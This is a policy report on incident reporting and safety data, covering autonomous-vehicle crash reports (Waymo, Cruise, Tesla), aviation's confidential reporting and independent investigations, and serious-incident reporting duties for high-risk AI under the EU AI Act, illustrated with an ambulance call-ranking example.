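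Jang found other ways the data can mislead. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for only "None" between 2021 and 2024 returns 456 crashes, of which 455 are Waymo's. Towing is also a misleading sign of severity, because fleet operators collect any car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's was.

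Jang's own method needs no mileage data. Like the disproportionality analysis used for drugs, it compares the share of reports that each type of crash makes up in each group. Single-vehicle crashes' share of driverless crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times their share of human-driven crashes, depending on which crashes Jang treated as serious enough for a police report. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the automated vehicle hit the car in front about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind, whereas human drivers hit the car in front as often as they are hit from behind. The method helps engineers see where driverless cars differ, but it doesn't measure how often they crash, since one fleet could have the same mix of crashes as another and twice as many per mile.

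### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. In 2025 its own researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. They found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, as eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported. The company has since extended the analysis on its website, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area:

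| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes, and number expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 3 and 58 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 80 and 437 |

The last column is approximate because it is calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

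Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They include only passenger vehicles on the types of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Finally, the researchers adjust for injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Without that adjustment, the human benchmark for crashes with any injury would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would drop from 82% to about 74%. The adjustment uses a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. The researchers don't adjust the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably favours the human drivers.

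Waymo chose these methods and its staff did the work, so an outside check is valuable. The IIHS study, published in July 2026, provides one for an earlier period. It compared 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police with 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion human-driven miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Waymo had 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.1 for human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026), a figure close to Waymo's own.

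According to Collision Repair Mag, Waymo vehicles crashed less often per mile than human drivers in San Francisco (35%), Los Angeles (71%) and Phoenix (76%), but 4% more often in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers at the overall rate would have had about two crashes over that distance, so one crash more or less would have changed the result substantially.

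The IIHS researchers still relied on crash reports and mileage from Waymo, so their study is not a full audit. But the study makes it unlikely that Waymo's advantage comes only from how the company built its benchmark.

Both comparisons measure Waymo against the average driver. David Harkey, the institute's president, pointed out in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that human drivers can be impaired or drowsy. A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Neither comparison covers freeways or country roads, and we can learn little from them about other companies' cars.

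### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Waymo's figures are strong evidence about injuries, which are fairly common. Deaths are much rarer, so a fleet can drive a long way without one even if it is no safer than a human driver.

Suppose a fleet has driven *N* miles without a death, and its true death rate is *λ* per mile. If deaths happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda N}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

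$$e^{-\lambda N} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

If the true death rate were higher than this, the chance of recording no deaths would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this method of calculating the upper limit the rule of three.

The death rate on US roads has been between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. If a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, we can show with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1.2 only if 3/*N* is no more than 1.2 per 100 million, which requires at least 250 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in 2016 with a rate of 1.09 and got 275 million.

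This is a hard test to pass. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would still expect 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and would have only a 22% chance of none. A death doesn't make the demonstration impossible, but it does make it longer:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |

By the time Waymo passed 250 million miles in the spring of 2026, one of its cars had been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and somebody died. Few people would blame the Waymo, but leaving the crash out would bias the comparison with human drivers in Waymo's favor, because the human death rate includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong.

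Comparing it with the national rate of 1.2 isn't fair either, because that rate counts each death once and divides by the miles driven by all vehicles. If two cars from different fleets collide and one person dies, the national total includes one death, but both fleets would record it. A fair benchmark would count every human-driven vehicle involved in a fatal crash and divide by the total miles those kinds of vehicles drive, including the ones that don't crash.

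The calculation also assumes that the rate stays the same, although companies keep updating the software and moving into new cities. If an update changes how the car drives, most of the 250 million miles are evidence about an older version. Differences in more common harms can be detected sooner. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, a fleet with no such crashes would need only about 14 million miles to show that its rate was lower. Regulators who want to judge a new version quickly therefore have to track injuries and airbag deployments, and assume that deaths will follow roughly the same pattern.

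### Using reports to find defects

NHTSA mainly uses the reports to decide what to investigate, which doesn't require a crash rate. On 6 May 2026 it opened an investigation into Avride, whose automated cars had crashed in Texas, after reviewing the company's reports and footage of several incidents. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), the crashes raised questions about how the cars changed lanes, responded to other vehicles and dealt with partly hidden stationary objects. A few detailed accounts of similar mistakes can be enough to justify an investigation, if the accounts are complete.

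Companies' written accounts of crashes can omit or obscure facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. Jang used a language model to judge from each account whether a crash would normally have been reported to the police, then compared its answers with the report's tick-box fields. In at least 20 of 112 crashes where an airbag had deployed, the written account didn't mention it. In 26 crashes, the points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified this from the account in only seven. Jang attributes the errors partly to the way operators frame their descriptions. The omissions may not be deliberate, since airbag deployment had its own field, but anyone who read only the written account would think the crash was milder.

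### Cruise's missing twenty feet

The most serious known omission involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA promptly, so a check of reporting deadlines would have found no problem. But its early reports described the first impact and left out that the car then dragged the pedestrian, which revealed the most about the car's software.

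California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the footage Cruise had shown it ended when the car first stopped. The department said it learned about the car's later movement from another government agency, and it then requested the full recording. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to regulators but that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It also found that the staff hadn't pointed out the dragging.

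The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and California's utilities regulator $112,500. It also admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. Losing the permits probably cost Cruise far more than these three payments. NHTSA's settlement also required Cruise to report how many vehicles it operated and how many miles they drove, which the order itself doesn't require.

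### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. The rules at the time required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays, and that it had fixed the problem.

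Investigators could compare the crash dates in Tesla's own filings with the dates the reports arrived, much as Everhart's team did with medical devices. A long gap doesn't prove a violation, because the reporting period starts when the company receives notice of the crash. To determine whether a report was late, investigators need Tesla's internal records of when each car sent its data and who could see it. Tesla had also submitted many of the reports in a single batch, so anyone measuring a trend has to use the date of each crash, as with Becton Dickinson's old device reports.

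NHTSA reviews police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to find crashes that companies did not report. In 2026 it rejected proposals for independent verification of every report, arguing that this would delay the information and add to the companies' work. Its approach may be adequate for robotaxis, since a car with no driver attracts attention when it crashes, but it is weaker for Level 2 systems. A police officer at the scene may be unable to tell whether driver assistance was on, and the carmaker may hold the only record that it was.

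## Confidential reports and independent investigations in aviation

Carmakers report crashes to the agency that can order them to recall their cars. Aviation has mandatory reports like these, but also a confidential channel for people who want to admit a mistake, and an accident investigator with no power to punish anyone.

Mandatory reports go to the regulator. As Poralla explains in *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (2026), EU law requires pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, and people who design or build aircraft to report any "occurrence" that poses a significant risk. An occurrence is a safety-related event that endangers an aircraft or a person, or could if nobody corrects it, so near misses count.

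Confidential systems take voluntary reports from many of the same people and conceal who sent them. A separate body investigates accidents. In the United States, this is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines an accident's probable cause and makes recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules and runs air traffic control, so the NTSB sometimes has to investigate the regulator's own work.

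### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way into Dulles Airport near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

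The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, then asked the space agency NASA to run it, because people would report more freely to an organisation that couldn't penalise them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and descends below the assigned altitude. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to the pilot's report:

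1. The pilot fills in a form online or on paper. One section, the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
3. If the report reveals a hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it.
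4. The analysts select some reports for full analysis. They may phone the pilot with questions, and they combine reports about the same event into one record.
5. NASA returns the stamped strip to the pilot as proof of filing, keeps no copy, and destroys the original report.
6. The anonymous record goes into a public database.

The analysts are pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired, and NASA doesn't let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. They don't verify the reports. Once NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot, the analysts can't ask follow-up questions, so the confidentiality that encourages people to report also limits later checking.

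NASA can't require recipients to act on its alerts, but some do. In 2023, after one alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted "X" so that crews wouldn't mistake a closed area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two of its charts disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern and arranged a correction.

### What the protection from penalties covers

The FAA does not ask NASA for reports and may not use them to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes or accidents. It could still learn of the pilot's mistake from radar or a controller, and then the stamped strip becomes valuable. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

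- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The waiver is a safe harbour, a rule that limits penalties for people who report promptly and truthfully. Pilots can file as many reports as they like, but if the FAA finds a pilot in violation, that pilot can't use the waiver again for five years. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme.

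The main EU law on aviation incident reporting is *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014). According to SKYbrary's *Regulation 376/2014*, airlines and other aviation organisations must pass on the details of a reportable occurrence within 72 hours of learning about it, and must also run a voluntary reporting system. The regulator sees the reports, so the law restricts how it can use them.

The UK kept the regulation after leaving the EU. Its version of the article *Protection of the information source* bars the aviation authority from bringing proceedings over an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from a report, though criminal law still applies. Employers may not penalise staff for what they report, and the article also protects other people named in a report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a profound failure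 of professional responsibility.

The American waiver still applies if radar has already exposed the mistake, but the European bar on proceedings doesn't. However, the American waiver binds only the FAA, so it doesn't stop an airline from disciplining its pilot. European regulators call their approach "just culture". In its review of the regulation, the European Commission found that organisations were submitting more reports, and more complete ones, but had trouble putting just culture into practice.

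### Why more reports can be good news

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million in total. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

Fatal airline crashes became much rarer while these reports multiplied. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, treats the number of reports as an indicator of changes in safety culture, meaning people's willingness to report. The number also depends on how much flying takes place. ASRS reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

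Other declines in reporting are harder to explain. The Air Charter Safety Foundation received 210 reports from its members in January 2025 and 146 in June. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) lists the time of year, better safety and lower participation as possible reasons, but the counts don't show which of these caused the decline. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine trends in general, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

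Reporting is much more complete for some kinds of aviation incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that the FAA learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. The median reporting rate for drug reactions was 6%. At least ten other systems supplement the FAA's main source of wildlife reports, so one person's failure to report matters less.

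### What near misses showed before the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. It was the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

There had been many near misses. The NTSB's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gave Congress several measures of them, which cover slightly different periods:

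| Events near the airport | Average per month |
|---|---|
| A helicopter and an airplane within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |
| Cockpit collision-avoidance systems telling pilots to climb or descend | 15 |
| A helicopter on either of two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| Close calls with helicopters that pilots reported through one voluntary programme | 1.5 |

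Dividing the reports by each of the other counts gives a reporting rate of 0.4%, 10% or 27%. None of these is the true rate, since the counts cover different events and other programmes received reports too. But the spread shows that calculating a reporting rate for near misses requires an agreed definition of a near miss.

Near misses are useful partly because there are so many. From January 2018 to February 2025, tracking data showed 348 encounters within 500 feet and one collision on those two routes. If such events are independent, a single collision is compatible with a long-run average anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 over a period of that length, so it gives almost no information about the underlying rate. For the encounters, the range is much narrower relative to the count, from about 312 to 387. Investigators could also map the encounters, and one of the clusters was at the accident site.

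The people involved in a near miss can also explain what they saw and what saved them. Both crews died in Washington, so investigators had to reconstruct their decisions from recordings.

The FAA had access to most of this information before the collision and missed the risk. One of its automated systems flagged 874 events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as near midair collisions, and Homendy says the reviews focused largely on compliance with the rules rather than risk. After a 2013 near collision in the same area, a group of local controllers proposed moving or removing the helicopter route. They also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but it refused because it used that term for hazards on the ground.

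### The weak evidence for near-miss ratios

Safety managers often quote a fixed ratio of near misses to injuries. The best-known comes from H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*, he wrote that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, proposed a ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses.

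Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's figures against his original records. His figure of 300 no-injury accidents could not have come from insurance claims, because people don't file claims for them. Bird had about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies, but took the near-miss figure from interviews with workers.

Such a ratio depends heavily on how a near miss is defined. In the Washington data, there were 348 near misses for the one collision when counting encounters within 500 feet, and 4,067 when counting those within 1,000 feet.

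Even if the ratio were accurate, preventing near misses would not necessarily prevent serious injuries in proportion. Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, but a workplace total mixes many kinds. Suppose a factory has 500 near misses a year from tripping, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious injury, and 100 involving a crane, each with a 1 in 100 chance. On average, it would have 1.05 serious injuries a year. If new flooring halves the number of trips, near misses fall by 42% but expected serious injuries fall by only 2%. An analyst therefore has to track each kind of near miss separately, and needs some evidence of how often each kind leads to harm.

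### Whether reporting made flying safer

NASA credits ASRS with contributing to several major changes, including training crews to work as a team, the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical phases of flight, and the collision-avoidance systems that airliners now carry. But NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

ASRS covered the whole country from the start, so there is no comparable group of pilots without it. A comparison of accident rates before and after 1976 would also include the effects of better engines, simulators, weather forecasts and navigation. The crash of TWA 514, which led to ASRS, also hastened an FAA requirement for airliners to carry equipment that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. That equipment addressed the same kind of accident at almost the same time as ASRS. Collision-avoidance systems may have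 begun with ASRS, as NASA says, but Congress made them mandatory after a 1986 midair collision over Cerritos, California.

The best evidence for reporting is individual repairs, such as the corrected chart, that can be traced from the report of a hazard to its fix. It is reasonable to think that thousands of such repairs prevented some accidents, but they don't show how many. The Washington collision shows that the benefit also depends on what recipients do with the reports. Controllers there filed about 40 voluntary reports a year and said they were comfortable doing so, yet the route stayed where it was.

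### Why the investigator is separate

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Washington collision included the FAA's placement of the helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the available data and act on recommendations. If the FAA had led the investigation, it would have had to reach those conclusions about itself.

The NTSB's independence didn't guarantee that the FAA would cooperate. Homendy says the FAA repeatedly failed to provide information investigators had asked for, or gave incomplete answers. The NTSB also can't impose its recommendations. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the NTSB asked the FAA to require air tour aircraft in busy areas to carry equipment that displays nearby traffic. The FAA declined in November 2024. At the NTSB's hearing on the Washington collision, an FAA official said the agency now supported a much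 wider requirement.

### What carries over to AI

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries and found that few systems aim both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the threat of a fine discourages the candid reports that others could learn from. Aviation uses separate channels for these two aims, and an AI regime could do the same. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need a similar variety of programmes, since knowledge of an incident may be spread across several organisations.

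The confidential channel is harder to copy. Pilots report on their own conduct and often share the danger, and their common training helps them learn from one another's mistakes. An AI company, by contrast, reports on a product it sells. If the provider of the ambulance service's call-ranking program released an update without testing it properly, a waiver for the company would protect a business decision. The closest equivalents to the pilot are the dispatcher who notices a bad ranking and the engineer who released the update, so proposals for an AI safe harbour have to specify whether it would protect such people, their employers, or both.

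Anonymity is also harder to provide for AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same type of airliner, but only a handful of engineers may know about a fault in one version of an AI system. Removing the company, product and version from a report might protect the engineer, but analysts need those details to connect the report with others. ASRS faced a milder form of this problem, and its database left out the make and model of aircraft until 1995.

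The EU's mandatory reporting by aircraft designers and manufacturers is a closer precedent for AI providers. But when an aircraft part fails, investigators can also get evidence the manufacturer doesn't control, from crews, controllers, radar and flight recorders. An AI provider may hold the only logs, so an independent investigator could do little without a legal right to access them.

Somebody also has to analyse the data routinely. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them, so that anyone can track how many occur over time. An ambulance service could similarly record, automatically, every call in which a dispatcher overrides the program's ranking, along with the total number of calls. Not every override would be a near miss, since dispatchers make mistakes too, but the count wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to file a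 report.

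## High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will legally require some of this automatic recording. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers or prioritising emergency calls. Others are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the high-risk duties until December 2027 or later, so most of the system described below is not yet in operation.

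### From automatic logs to incident reports

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system is working. The article specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. The provider of a program that ranks emergency calls decides which events are relevant. The provider could log each ranking without the words that led to it, and argue that this was enough.

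Providers (under Article 19) and deployers (under Article 26) must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, sets a different one. Providers must keep their technical documentation until ten years after the system goes on the market. An investigator in the eighth year can therefore read how the system was supposed to work, but the logs of what it did during an earlier incident may have been deleted.

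Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using it.

Under Article 72, the provider must run post-market monitoring throughout the system's life, following a written plan. The provider of the call-ranking program might compare its rankings each month with what ambulance crews found on arrival. This longitudinal monitoring could reveal a fault that nobody had complained about. But the Act doesn't specify what to measure, and the provider doesn't have to publish the results.

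The Commission was originally supposed to impose a standard template for these monitoring plans. In July 2026, the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. According to its preamble, providers need the flexibility to fit monitoring to their own organisation. But two providers of call-ranking programs may then measure different things, in which case an authority cannot tell whose program is safer.

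Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident occurred. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under Article 55.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the Act, an AI incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

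- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies complained that many of these terms were vague or undefined, according to DLA Piper (2025). The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, proposes more precise definitions. Serious harm to health includes an injury that puts someone in hospital or prolongs a hospital stay. To count as serious, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price and leave the property unfit for its intended use.

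The threshold for disruption to infrastructure is much higher, because it must be irreversible as well as serious. The draft's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can restore. A week-long blackout might not qualify if engineers fully restored power, although any death it caused would count under the first heading.

Under the draft, the third heading covers only breaches that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, although its wording omits "serious" and might seem to include any breach of discrimination law. One example in the draft is a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods. A single rejected borrower or job applicant could rarely show such exclusion, so someone has to compare many decisions to find a reportable breach.

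Near misses don't count, because the definition requires actual harm. If a dispatcher overrides a bad ranking before it causes harm, Article 73 requires no report. The authority might still hear about the fault through the deployer's duty to warn of risks, but only if the ambulance service sees one corrected call as a sign of a wider problem.

### The deadlines and what starts the clock

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a web page that reproduces the provision, sets out three time limits:

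| Type of serious incident | Report at the latest |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other | 15 days after becoming aware |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The draft guidance applies the two-day reporting limit only if the breach is also a serious incident.

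These deadlines are outer limits. In most cases, the provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. The provider can file an incomplete report first and complete it later. The draft template has five sections, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*, so a provider with only two days may well need that option.

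The reporting period begins when the provider becomes aware of "the serious incident", and by definition an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that knows about a death but sincerely believes its software did not lead to it could therefore argue that the period never began. The US order on vehicle crashes avoids this problem by treating even an unverified complaint as notice.

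The article also mentions the deployer's awareness "where applicable". That could mean the provider's time limit starts when the ambulance service learns of the death. The draft counts from the provider's own awareness, so a deployer that is slow to inform the provider delays the whole process.

Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives the maximum fine for breaking the reporting rules as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. However, Article 73, which contains those rules, isn't on the Act's list of provisions whose breach carries this fine. The penalty for a late report may therefore depend on national law, or on whether the delay also breached a listed provision.

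### A cardiac arrest ranked too low

Suppose the call-ranking program from the earlier examples is fully covered by the Act and isn't a medical device. A woman calls because her husband has collapsed and is making snoring noises. He is in cardiac arrest, and the noises are gasps. The program classifies him as breathing normally and ranks the call low. The ambulance arrives after half an hour, and he dies.

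The crew may realise that the call should have had top priority, but they may not know that software ranked it. His wife may not know either. In this example, a clinician who reviews deaths for the ambulance service listens to the recording six days later and suspects the program. The deadlines would then run as follows:

| Day | What happens | Source of the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program ranks the call too low and the patient dies | |
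| 6 | The clinician identifies a possible serious incident | None |
| 7 | The ambulance service has told the provider, then any importer or distributor and the authority | "Immediately" in Article 26, within 24 hours in the draft |
| 8 | If the provider hasn't answered, the ambulance service takes over its duties | 24 hours in the draft |
| 17 | The provider's report reaches the authority | 10 days from the provider's awareness |
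| 24 | The authority has taken appropriate measures | 7 days from the report |

The provider should report well before day 17, because it has to report as soon as it suspects a link. It would struggle to claim that it suspected nothing after receiving a clinician's account of the call. The authority can take measures such as ordering a recall or withdrawing the program from the market. It must notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

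The weakest point is the gap between the death and the clinician's review, which has no deadline. If nobody had reviewed the call, the later deadlines would never have started. The provider can reduce this risk through its instructions, for example by telling ambulance services to check every low-ranked call in which the patient died.

The ambulance service's notice to the authority also makes the provider's duty to report easier to check. An inspector can compare the notice with any report from the provider to see whether that report was late or missing.

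### What it means to cause a death "indirectly"

Under the draft guidance, the death can count as a reportable incident even though the program didn't cause the patient's heart to stop and a human dispatcher decided when to send the ambulance. The guidance gives a very similar example, in which an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find.

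The draft excludes harm from use that is both wrong and unexpected. If the program had ranked the call first and the dispatcher had ignored it, the provider would have nothing to report. Harm from foreseeable misuse still counts, so if dispatchers under pressure routinely accept rankings without listening to the caller, the provider probably has to report any harm that results.

The harder question is whether the patient would have lived. Under the draft, a malfunction is a cause if, without it, "the harm in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. Most people whose hearts stop outside hospital die even when help comes quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12 in 100 such patients survive if an ambulance arrives within eight minutes, but only 2 in 100 if it takes half an hour. Of the 98 who die after the late arrival, 10 would have lived with a fast one.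 The probability that the delay cost this patient his life is

$$\frac{12 - 2}{100 - 2} = \frac{10}{98} \approx 10\%$$

If a provider had to report a death only when the patient would probably have survived without the program's mistake, it would report none of the 98 deaths, even though the mistakes caused ten of them. Better evidence about each patient might identify some of the ten, but many would remain uncertain.

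The words "in its concrete form" may support the opposite reading. Lawyers can read them to mean this death, at this time, so a mistake that brought the death forward by an hour would be enough. Article 73 also requires a report as soon as the provider suspects a link. Reporting all 98 is safer for a provider and much more useful to an analyst, who can compare the number of deaths with the number expected. But if some providers report on suspicion and others wait for a probable cause, their totals won't be comparable.

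### Which records would settle it

An investigator has to separate a bad ranking from a bad transcript, a dispatcher's decision and a shortage of ambulances. The answers are in different places:

| Question | Record | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the caller say? | The audio recording | Ambulance service |
| What information did the program receive? | The program's input log | Provider or ambulance service |
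| What did it return, and which version was running? | The program's output log | Provider or ambulance service |
| Did the dispatcher follow the ranking? | The log of rankings displayed and overridden | Ambulance service |
| Was an ambulance free nearby? | Vehicle tracking | Ambulance service |
| Could faster help have saved the patient? | The crew's notes and medical records | Ambulance service or hospital |

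Article 12 covers only what the AI system records, so it mainly helps investigators check the program's inputs and outputs. It doesn't require anyone to keep the audio or the vehicle data. If the program logged "snoring" and "unconscious" as inputs and still returned a low rank, the fault is probably in the ranking. If it logged "sleeping", the investigator should look at the transcription, which may be another company's product.

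The provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. Under the draft, such changes include updating the software of the components involved, overwriting training data and modifying log files.

This rule requires the provider to inform the authority before fixing a dangerous program, but not to wait for permission. The provider can save a copy of the faulty version, send a short notice and install the fix the same day, so the faulty version doesn't have to keep running while officials examine it.

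Routine deletion is a less obvious threat to the evidence. If the ambulance service's computers erase every log after six months, nobody has altered the AI system, so it isn't clear that the rule applies. To preserve the logs, the service would have to stop the deletion itself once it suspected an incident. If the widow complained in the seventh month and nobody had suspected an incident before then, the program's log could already have been legally deleted.

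### The guidance is still a draft

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced the draft guidance and its template on 26 September, nearly eight weeks late, and invited comments until 7 November. The draft contains several placeholders where examples or criteria should be. A later Commission text on the July 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, listed the guidance as still in preparation. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

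The 24-hour limits in the ambulance example, the narrow reading of fundamental rights and the test for indirect causation could therefore all change, and they would not bind the courts even in a final version. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for separate guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*.

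### What the 2026 amendments did to the start date

The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the test for high-risk systems and most of the duties of providers and deployers. Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, including emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed tying the start to the availability of technical standards, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

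The Omnibus postponed the sections containing Articles 12, 19 and 26, but not the later chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. Those two articles have therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date artificialintelligenceact.eu still gives for Article 73. A company could easily conclude that it already has to report.

The reporting duty in Article 73 almost certainly has no practical effect yet. It applies to providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which sets the test for what is high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Until that test applies, no system has the legal status that triggers a report.

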